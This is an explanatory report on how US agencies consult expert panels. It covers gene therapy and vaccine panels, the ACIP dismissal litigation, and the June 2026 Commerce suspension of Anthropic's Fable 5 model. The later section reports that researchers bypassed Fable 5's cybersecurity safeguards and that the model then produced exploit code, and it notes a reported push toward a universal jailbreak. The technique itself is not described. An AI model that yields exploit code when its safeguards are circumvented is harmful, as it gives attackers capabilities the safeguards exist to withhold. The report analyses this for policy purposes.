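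In 2019 NIH stopped registering new gene therapy protocols and stopped convening the RAC to review them. It tried to keep a public forum by replacing the RAC with a new panel, NExTRAC, which discussed emerging biotechnologies in general. This approach is reasonable, since many ethical questions are the same for every trial of a given technique. But a new protocol could no longer oblige the panel to take up a subject. At its first meeting, NExTRAC named the transplanting of animal organs into people as a possible topic but never examined it in depth. Cargill, a critic of the 2019 change, regards this as the panel's failure to do its job, while Finch and Gostin attribute it largely to the panel's structure and limited resources.

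Lawrence Gostin chaired the Institute of Medicine study that recommended cutting back the reviews. He and Alexandra Finch now argue that an advisory forum is unlikely to slow regulation and that public deliberation should continue on a permanent, properly funded basis. By the time they made this argument, NIH had also closed its forum, NExTRAC. Members learned in May 2025 that the panel would end as part of a federal efficiency drive, and they met for the last time that September. NIH's director told them that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues," but it was not clear what those would be.

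## Vaccines: expert panels when time is short

Gene therapy researchers might wait about three months for the RAC to discuss their trial in public. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials got advice on vaccines from two expert panels much faster, sometimes within a day or two. FDA's vaccine panel advises on whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get the vaccine.

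In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The lawsuit over his changes has tested whether CDC must consult the committee at all, and how much a duty to consult matters if the official who oversees the decision also picks the experts.

### Advice within days

In an emergency, FDA can authorize a vaccine before it has enough evidence for full approval. Its refer-or-explain rule covers only full approvals, so FDA could have authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines without consulting a panel. But in October 2020, it said it expected to hold a public panel meeting before authorizing any of them.

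The table shows what happened then and in three later episodes.

| Date | Question | Panel's vote | Decision | Days from vote to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2020 | Do the Pfizer vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks for people aged 16 and over? | FDA's panel: 17–4, one abstention | FDA authorized it on December 11 | 1 |
| April 23, 2021 | Should adults get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine again after a pause? | ACIP: 10–4, one abstention | FDA and CDC lifted the pause that day | 0 |
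| September 17, 2021 | Should everyone aged 16 and over be able to get a Pfizer booster? | FDA's panel: 2–16 | FDA authorized boosters for narrower groups on September 22 | 5 |
| September 23, 2021 | Should CDC recommend boosters for people exposed to the virus at work? | ACIP: 6–9 | CDC recommended them on September 24 | 1 |
| November 19, 2021 | Should all adults be able to get a booster? | ACIP: 11–0; FDA did not ask its panel | FDA and CDC agreed that day | 0 |
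| December 9, 2021 | Should 16- and 17-year-olds get a booster? | Neither panel voted | FDA and CDC agreed that day | none |
| March 13, 2025 | Which strains should the next flu vaccine contain? | FDA canceled its panel's meeting | FDA chose the strains that day | none |

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied for authorization on November 20, 2020, and FDA immediately set a date for the panel. Agency staff reviewed the data before the panel met, so the meeting probably added little time. Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days before the United States did, but its regulator had also consulted outside experts.

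The tight schedule limited what the panel could contribute. FDA could hardly have rewritten its decision overnight, and the panel had to answer a single yes-or-no question. Some members who voted no were worried about the thin data on 16- and 17-year-olds, but they could not support the vaccine for adults only.

On April 13, 2021, CDC and FDA recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine before ACIP met to discuss it. Six women, among nearly seven million people vaccinated, had developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. ACIP met the next day but postponed its vote because it wanted more data. When it met again on April 23, officials had confirmed 15 cases, all in women. The panel voted to resume vaccinating all adults, and FDA added a warning about the clots.

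Officials could follow this advice without admitting a mistake, because the pause was temporary and the panel advised on what to do next rather than on whether the pause had been right. Waiting was also easier because the country had two other vaccines. In December 2021, ACIP changed its advice because more cases had come to light, and recommended those two vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's.

### Boosters: two panels and a moving question

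FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval in August 2021. The refer-or-explain rule now applied, so FDA had to either refer the application to its expert panel or explain why it had not. It did not consult the panel, and explained in its approval letter that the application had raised no concerns or controversial issues that would have benefited from a discussion.

That same month, federal health officials announced a plan to offer boosters to all adults from late September. Neither panel had yet considered the idea. FDA's panel then voted against offering boosters to everyone but unanimously supported them for people aged 65 and over and those at high risk of severe disease. In an informal poll, it also supported them for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. FDA authorized boosters for all three groups.

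ACIP voted against recommending boosters for the workers. Rochelle Walensky, then CDC's director, departed from its advice within hours and publicly explained why. In less than a week, the two panels had reached different conclusions about the same people, but FDA's panel had considered whether the workers should have access to a booster, while ACIP had considered whether the government should recommend one. Still, an official who hears from two panels is more likely to find support for what they already want to do.

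In November FDA authorized boosters for all adults without asking its panel, which had rejected a very similar proposal two months earlier. FDA said the panel had already discussed boosters at length and the new requests raised no questions that needed more discussion. FDA did have new evidence, including a trial of about 10,000 people, and ACIP's unanimous vote suggests that FDA's panel might have changed its mind too. But FDA treated the earlier meeting as sufficient consultation even though the panel had given the opposite answer.

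### One meeting for many flu vaccines

Flu vaccines change almost every year because the viruses do. Each February the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter, and the FDA's panel normally meets within a few weeks to vote on the strains for the US vaccine. Manufacturers then update their vaccines without running new trials to test whether each one prevents flu. The strains are chosen this early because companies need about six months to make the doses.

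One meeting can therefore cover every manufacturer's update. The arrangement resembles a change control plan for a medical device, except that outside experts advise on the change itself each year. It works because everyone knows roughly when the update will come and what kind of change it will involve.

In 2025 FDA canceled the panel meeting it had planned for March 13. It announced the strains that day after consulting government experts, including some from CDC and the Department of Defense. The choices matched the World Health Organization's, so canceling the meeting probably didn't change the vaccine, but outsiders lost their chance to question the choices in public. A year earlier, the panel had publicly supported dropping a strain that nobody had detected since March 2020, a change that affected every manufacturer.

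### The dismissal of the immunization committee

ACIP has more influence than most advisory panels because several laws refer to its recommendations. Once CDC's director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the recommended vaccine at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, veterans' health benefits and a federal program that buys vaccines for children also depend on ACIP's advice or the schedule it sets.

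Brian Murphy, the federal district judge who heard the lawsuit, described the main changes of 2025 and 2026 in the findings of *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Date | Change | ACIP's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2025 | Kennedy orders CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | None |
| June 9–11, 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members and names the first replacements | None |
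| June 2025 | CDC's advice turns against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative | The new committee votes for the change |
| September 2025 | COVID-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision instead of a routine recommendation | The new committee votes for the change |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination becomes an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | The new committee votes 8–3 for the change |
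| January 5, 2026 | CDC cuts the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 | None |

A vaccine can still be available after CDC stops recommending it routinely. A routine recommendation makes vaccination the default. Under "shared clinical decision-making," CDC's term for an individual decision, doctors and patients discuss each case without that default.

Kennedy justified the dismissals by pointing to the old members' financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (The Defender, 2026). The Defender is the news site of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair and that has tried to join the lawsuit.

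The government defended the January changes as a way to restore trust in vaccines and so raise vaccination rates. President Trump had asked the health department to compare the US schedule with those of other developed countries. Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, cited talks with officials from Japan, Germany, Denmark, the CDC and the FDA. The government's lawyers told Murphy that both sides believed in vaccines and disagreed about how to encourage people to take them.

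### Did CDC have to consult?

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), other medical groups and several patients sued, arguing that the government had changed vaccine policy without following the required process and that the new committee lacked the expertise and balance the law requires.

Murphy's ruling of March 16, 2026 was preliminary, so he decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the main points.

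No single law expressly requires CDC to consult ACIP before it changes the vaccine schedule. Judge Murphy inferred the duty from the laws that tie insurance and other benefits to ACIP's recommendations. He reasoned that the references to ACIP in those laws would have no purpose if CDC could write the schedule by itself. The government relied on the health secretary's general power to assist and advise the states on public health, but he held that the more specific laws took priority. He also noted that CDC had for decades based its schedules on ACIP's recommendations.

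This makes consultation mandatory but leaves open how far the advice binds CDC. Murphy held that CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations. He did not decide whether CDC could adopt a schedule that departed from them, because O'Neill had acted without the committee.

The government argued that the schedule is only advice, and that CDC has discretion over whether to issue one and what to consider in writing it. When Murphy asked whether a court could review even a recommendation to get a shot that causes measles, the government's lawyers said it could not.

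In a more moderate version of the government's argument, Congress may have wanted ACIP to decide which vaccines insurers must cover, while leaving CDC free to give the public different medical advice. Murphy answered that the two are linked in practice, since ACIP makes no recommendations apart from the schedule and CDC publishes no separate schedule. He added that the schedule affects doctors' legal liability. His evidence included a social media post in which Kennedy warned the AAP that recommendations outside CDC's official list did not have the same legal protection.

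The ruling had a second basis that would apply even if no law required consultation. CDC had abandoned a long-standing practice, and the only explanation in the record was that the president had asked for the changes, which the judge considered inadequate. Like the EU judges in *Alpharma*, he accepted that some circumstances might justify skipping the experts, but the agency would have to explain them. An agency that has always consulted a panel may therefore face something close to a refer-or-explain rule, although Congress never wrote one.

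Murphy granted the plaintiffs no relief against Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines, even though the government accepted that nobody had consulted ACIP. The order might have been only an instruction to CDC, which a court could not review. If it was a final decision, CDC's later changes to the schedule had probably replaced it, so blocking it would achieve nothing. The plaintiffs' announcement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (American College of Physicians, 2026), incorrectly described the injunction as overturning the May order.

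This part of the ruling shows a weakness in relying on courts to enforce consultation. An official can issue an order without consulting anyone, and the agency can carry it out and revise it before a judge considers the original.

### Was the new committee lawful?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires panels that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and in relation to the panel's work. Murphy had to decide how that requirement applied to a vaccine committee.

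He relied largely on the government's own documents. ACIP's charter calls for members with expertise in areas such as immunization, vaccine research or vaccine safety, and a separate plan describes how to recruit them. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and included wide advertising and a steering committee review. The new appointments took less than four months even by the longest estimate, and Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals.

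The committee had 15 members at the time of the ruling. The judge found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed but did not examine. Six others, including a psychiatrist and an emergency physician, appeared to have no relevant expertise. The remaining three had some connection to the field, but apparently not enough to count as experts.

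The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and that together they had a wide range of clinical and research experience. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management whom the judge placed among the three, told The Defender he was puzzled that a judge felt able to evaluate the members' qualifications. The objection has some force, because judges have no special ability to tell a good vaccine expert from a bad one. But Murphy mainly compared the members' published credentials with the government's own criteria, and the government had offered little evidence beyond short summaries on the committee's website.

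The judge put on hold the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members, and every vote of the committee they had served on. Because he considered the whole appointment process tainted, the 13 included four he had not found unqualified. He refused to bar ACIP from meeting, saying it was up to the health department to assemble a lawful committee. However, the two remaining members were too few for a quorum, and the ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

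Murphy said it was a close call whether the plaintiffs would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. He accepted evidence that doctors were doing unpaid work to explain the new recommendations to patients and that medical groups were spending money to help their members cope. Neither could recover those costs from the government.

### The appeal

The government appealed in late April, and in June its lawyers asked the appeals court to speed up the case. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) challenged only the hold on the 13 appointments. The January vaccine schedule therefore stays blocked while the case continues, and the appeals court may not need to rule on whether CDC had to consult ACIP.

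The government's main argument is that appointing someone to an advisory committee harms nobody, and that any harm comes later, if the CDC's director adopts the committee's recommendation. Woodward and Zorn (2026) accepted in *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* that courts can enforce the balance requirement, but said they should do so by reviewing decisions that rely on an unbalanced committee rather than each member's appointment.

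They also pointed to an apparent contradiction in the plaintiffs' case. If CDC ignored ACIP when it changed the schedule in January, the committee's membership can't have caused that change. This is a good point about the January schedule, but it doesn't apply to the committee's own votes, such as the one on hepatitis B.

If courts reviewed only final decisions, judges would stay out of most disputes about who belongs on a panel, but a decision would remain in effect until a court stopped it. This limit would also do little about a panel that fails to act, because if an unqualified committee declined to recommend a useful new vaccine, there might be no decision to challenge.

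The government has argued on appeal that ACIP's paralysis prevents any change to vaccine recommendations. That seems inconsistent with its argument before Murphy that CDC could change the schedule without the committee. The government may just be accepting his ruling for now, but its argument on appeal also shows how much of the system depends on having a panel.

In July the government still expected a quick decision, and its lawyers cited the plaintiffs' estimate that a ruling was likely in August (*Defendants' Reply in Support of Renewed Motion to Stay Proceedings Pending Appeal*, 2026). The appeals court did not hear oral arguments until October 6. At the hearing, government lawyer Matthew Zorn asked the judges to cancel the hold so that Kennedy could "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work" (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*,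 2026). One of the judges said he couldn't tell what authority Murphy's order was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

The AAP's lawyers asked the court to keep the hold in place. According to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, they argued that the new committee broke the law and that the AAP could sue because its representatives had taken part in ACIP's work. The court had not ruled by late October. A group of states has filed a similar lawsuit, which New York joined shortly before the hearing.

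### A panel that cannot meet

ACIP has not met since December 2025. On August 5, 2026, the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but it has no ACIP recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for the vaccine after his insurer refused to cover it.

Insurers can cover the vaccine voluntarily, but the missing recommendation could delay when they have to. For plans that follow the calendar year, a recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage mandatory from January 2028, but one a month later could delay that until January 2029. In some states, pharmacists also can't give a vaccine that ACIP hasn't recommended, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*.

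The two sides blame each other for the empty seats. Experts told *The Guardian* that nothing stops Kennedy from appointing a new committee through the proper process. The government fears that the plaintiffs would challenge any new members. Its reply brief, by Woodward and Zorn, quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying, "you can rest assured that we will act." In October, the CDC began seeking nominations for new members.

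The government's claim of urgency is reasonable, since flu vaccination starts in the fall. But the government waited about six weeks to appeal and another six to request a fast schedule, according to the filings listed in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

### What a duty protects when the official picks the panel

A duty to consult a panel no longer guarantees independent advice if the same official can dismiss its members and choose their replacements, but it may still keep some of the process public. ACIP's new members had to meet and vote in public, and three of them opposed the change on hepatitis B. Their dissent is now on the record for doctors, journalists and judges to use.

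The government bypassed ACIP in January 2026 even though Kennedy had chosen the committee's members by then. Officials may have wanted to move quickly because the president had asked for a fast review, or they may have worried that even a sympathetic committee would ask inconvenient questions. Either way, consulting the committee would have required them to present the evidence for each change at a public meeting.

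Rules on who may serve can protect a panel's independence better than a duty to consult alone. But the balance requirement is vague, and the documents that made it specific in this case came from the government. In December 2025, federal regulations stopped requiring committees like ACIP to have a membership plan. ACIP still had one when Murphy ruled, but the government could try to replace it with a weaker version.

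Letting someone else nominate the members would help only if the nominators don't answer to the official who appoints them. The pesticide panel's nominees come partly from NIH, which is outside EPA. Nominations from NIH would give ACIP little protection, because the health secretary oversees both NIH and CDC.

A duty to consult also needs a rule for what happens when there is no working panel. EPA can go ahead if its panel doesn't comment within 30 days, which keeps decisions from stalling. If the health secretary had the same freedom, he could avoid ACIP's advice by leaving its seats empty. Letting existing members stay until lawful replacements take over would be safer. Under that rule, the committee could have kept working while the courts decided whether Kennedy's appointments were valid.

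## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5: a deployment decision without a required panel

When US officials paused a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, a standing panel met the next day to discuss the pause. The Department of Commerce had no such panel on June 12, 2026, when it restricted two of the most capable AI models then available, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No law clearly required the department to consult outside experts, and nothing public suggests that it did. Anthropic, which makes the models, shut both down worldwide the same evening. Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

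### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model," one whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government could also choose those partners together.

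The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other federal officials. The order does not provide for an outside expert panel or a procedure for handling a flaw discovered after release, such as the one in Fable 5. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license.

The order gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

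### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

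Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, and the government acted within about 24 hours (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving any "foreign person," anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and applied "until further notice," according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled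 both models for everyone.

The company's technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not cover Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve each organization that used it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

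### Who advised the government

The best public evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that he had told a House committee that the June 12 order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications, but BIS can impose a new license requirement on a single company without their formal agreement.

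Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI. It is unclear from his reported answers whether CAISI had checked Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter.

There is some reason to doubt that it had. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired CAISI's new director within days of his hiring. He added that the rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Mythos and unable to communicate with other agencies. Ball's account is partly second-hand. Even a thorough assessment by CAISI would not have been equivalent to consulting an expert panel, because CAISI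 belongs to the department that made the decision.

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That testing may have been very useful, but it came before Amazon's report, so officials could not use it to judge how serious the new finding was. Amazon was hardly a neutral adviser, since it sells access to Anthropic's models and develops its own.

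The government had more advice before it reversed the order. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with officials and Amazon, and that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and a new version. CAISI has not published its findings. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports on models. Public accounts of this stage do not mention an outside panel.

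Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is a good guide to what remains unknown. They asked:

- which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evidence, and what they had found;
- whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard;
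- when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, and whether they had asked it to pause or fix the model voluntarily;
- what criteria would determine when access could return, and who would make that decision.

The members wanted answers by June 26, but no public reply is known. Kessler's testimony covered only part of the first question.

### The reasons each side gave

The table compares the government's stated reasons with Anthropic's. Anthropic gave its account as an interested party, with a great deal of money and reputation at stake.

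| Decision | The government's reason | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| June 12: license required for foreign access | The letter cited laws on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence but did not describe the threat. Kessler later cited an evaluation of the risks. | Officials had learned of a narrow way past the safeguards, which gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models. |
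| June 26: some partners may use Mythos 5 | Commerce gave no detailed public reason. | The government had approved access for US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. |
| June 30: controls lifted | Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. | A new safeguard blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. |

Officials gave a few more details outside the letters. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said Anthropic had promised in return to watch for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

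A ban on foreign users is an odd response to a weakness that an American criminal could exploit just as well. It makes more sense if the government's main concern was China, as RANE (2026) reported. But the worldwide ban also cut off British and Canadian users, and Lutnick did not explain why a narrower one would not have been enough.

Anthropic's account became less reassuring over time. On June 12 it said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The company may have learned more between the two statements, since it complained at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

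The two sides disagree most about what the bypass made possible. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government said it gave Fable 5 Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic says it tested the same tasks on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, this demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. However, Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself. The demonstration also showed only the minimum the bypass could do, so someone would have had to try it on harder targets to find its limits.

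### The treatment of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in the same weeks and showed the government the model's abilities beforehand. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Gold reports that it also objected to making such government control over access the long-term default. The limited rollout lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy.

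On that day OpenAI and Anthropic could each offer their newest cyber-capable model only to partners known to the government. But OpenAI had received a request and could plan its launch around the limit, while Anthropic had received an order backed by penalties and had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

There may be good reasons for the difference. Fable 5 was already public, and someone had reported a specific way around its safeguards. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so it could limit access without cutting anyone off, and no similar report about that model had become public. Willingness to cooperate explains less, because Anthropic says it also let the government test its safeguards before release.

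GPT-5.5 may be a better test of equal treatment. It was already on sale and remained unrestricted, although Anthropic says it could do everything the Amazon report showed Fable 5 doing. If Commerce had confirmed this claim, it would have needed another reason to restrict only Fable 5, such as evidence that the bypass worked on much harder tasks. Commerce has not published any comparison of the models.

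Ball attributes both cases to the administration's lack of a standard for deciding when a model as capable as Mythos was safe to release. Without one, he thinks, it would refuse every company that asked. His essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. Refusing every company would treat them equally, but the two releases in early July suggest that officials were willing to approve models after some negotiation. Outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same test to both releases.

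### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company confidentially that it needs a license for certain exports. He cited two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other allowing a license requirement when an export might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia.

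The most basic doubt is whether using an AI model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but not the software. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS's existing powers may not cover it.

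Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, since export rules generally do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. The essay also questions why Lutnick relied on a provision about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

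The law on emerging technologies may also contain a limited duty to consult. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the "interagency and public notice process" that the law requires for identifying such technologies, and if not, why it thought it could skip that step. Kessler thought an "is informed" letter needs no review by other agencies. A court might disagree, but the process the members cited would involve other officials and the public rather than an expert panel.

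Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had lost access to Fable 5. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion's chief executive worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

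The lawsuit's status is unclear, as press coverage reports no ruling, settlement or dismissal. The government could argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls a week later. If a court agreed, the legal questions would remain open for the next suspension.

### Was it right to act within a day?

The argument for acting quickly is that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, could be very dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Amazon's technique had given every Fable 5 user those abilities, attackers could have done serious damage in a weekend. Even Ball, who called the order "cartoonish," considers the security concerns legitimate.

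Officials may also have had other warnings. Four days before the order, the head of the UK institute's testing team reportedly said the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat Fable 5's safeguards across many kinds of task. This account is third-hand, from News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), which also contradicts Anthropic's timeline by claiming that Fable 5 was back online before July. Progress toward a universal jailbreak is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found one.

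The quick reversal does not prove the order was a mistake. Anthropic added a new safeguard between June 12 and June 30, and an agency should lift a restriction once a company has fixed the problem. The reversal looks fairly good by the standard of reasoned change, though it would look better if Commerce had published the test results that persuaded it.

Critics have a stronger argument about what officials knew on June 12. Nobody has publicly identified an evaluator who, before Lutnick signed the letter, had reproduced Amazon's result, compared it with results from other models or measured its extent. According to Anthropic, CAISI later agreed that even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI confirmed this, it would be hard to explain why one reported failure of those safeguards justified a worldwide restriction.

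The dispute between Anthropic and the administration makes the missing evidence more important. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's terms for military use. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and that dispute is still in court (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. An independent opinion would have protected the government too, by showing that it had a technical reason to act.

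On the public evidence, a pause of a day or two seems defensible, because officials could not quickly rule out a serious threat. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days without a published finding is much harder to defend. Unlike EPA's emergency pesticide orders, Lutnick's letter had no expiry date and did not require anyone to review the decision afterwards.

### What a panel could have examined

Suppose the government had a small group of specialists on call, with security clearances and access to both the model and Amazon's report.

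**Within 24 hours**, the panel could have tried to reproduce Amazon's result and run the same tasks on other public models. Anthropic says it had made a rough comparison by the evening of June 12, so a day would probably have been enough. The panel could also have asked Amazon who else knew the technique. If only a few researchers did, waiting a little longer would have carried less risk. The panel might then have suggested a narrower emergency step, such as sending more of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model.

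**Within 72 hours**, the panel could have tested the technique on unfamiliar software and harder tasks to see whether it unlocked one behavior or many, and tested whether a person with little training could use the results in an attack. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days, so the panel could also have asked the company to search the records since launch for signs that anyone else had used the technique. The 72 hours would have ended on Monday evening, June 15, the day Anthropic's staff met officials at Commerce.

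The panel could have examined the new safeguard within two weeks. Anthropic built it, and CAISI tested it, in less than three weeks. Panel members could have tried variations of the original technique and measured how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges. They could then have written a classified report for officials and a short public summary.

Even two weeks would not have been enough to prove that Fable 5 had no other weaknesses. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. A panel can estimate how difficult and harmful a bypass is, but officials have to decide how much risk to accept.

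### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary review framework on August 1, within the 60 days the executive order allowed. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration then showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it. It mostly left out smaller companies and developers of open-source models. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework.

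Secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tasks would help developers train their models to pass and might help attackers too. De Mooy argues that the government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limit, and what happens when it expires. She points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as encryption strength, even though some assessment methods are classified.

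Participation is also less voluntary than the order suggests. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. Developers therefore have a strong reason to take part to avoid a sudden restriction, even though they may not know what standard their models must meet.

The NSA director helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors. The other officials the director consults all work for the same administration.

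## AI rules already in force: Europe's optional panel and China's expert re-examination

When the US government restricted Fable 5, it had no standing panel of outside AI experts to consult. The European Union now has one, called the Scientific Panel. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can usually act without consulting the panel, but the panel can issue alerts on its own initiative. China instead puts the duty on developers. For certain kinds of AI work, outside experts must re-examine the project after the developer's own ethics committee has reviewed it and before the work begins.

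### Who sits on Europe's panel

The European Commission appointed 60 members to the panel on June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research organizations and civil society, as the Commission explains on its page about the panel.

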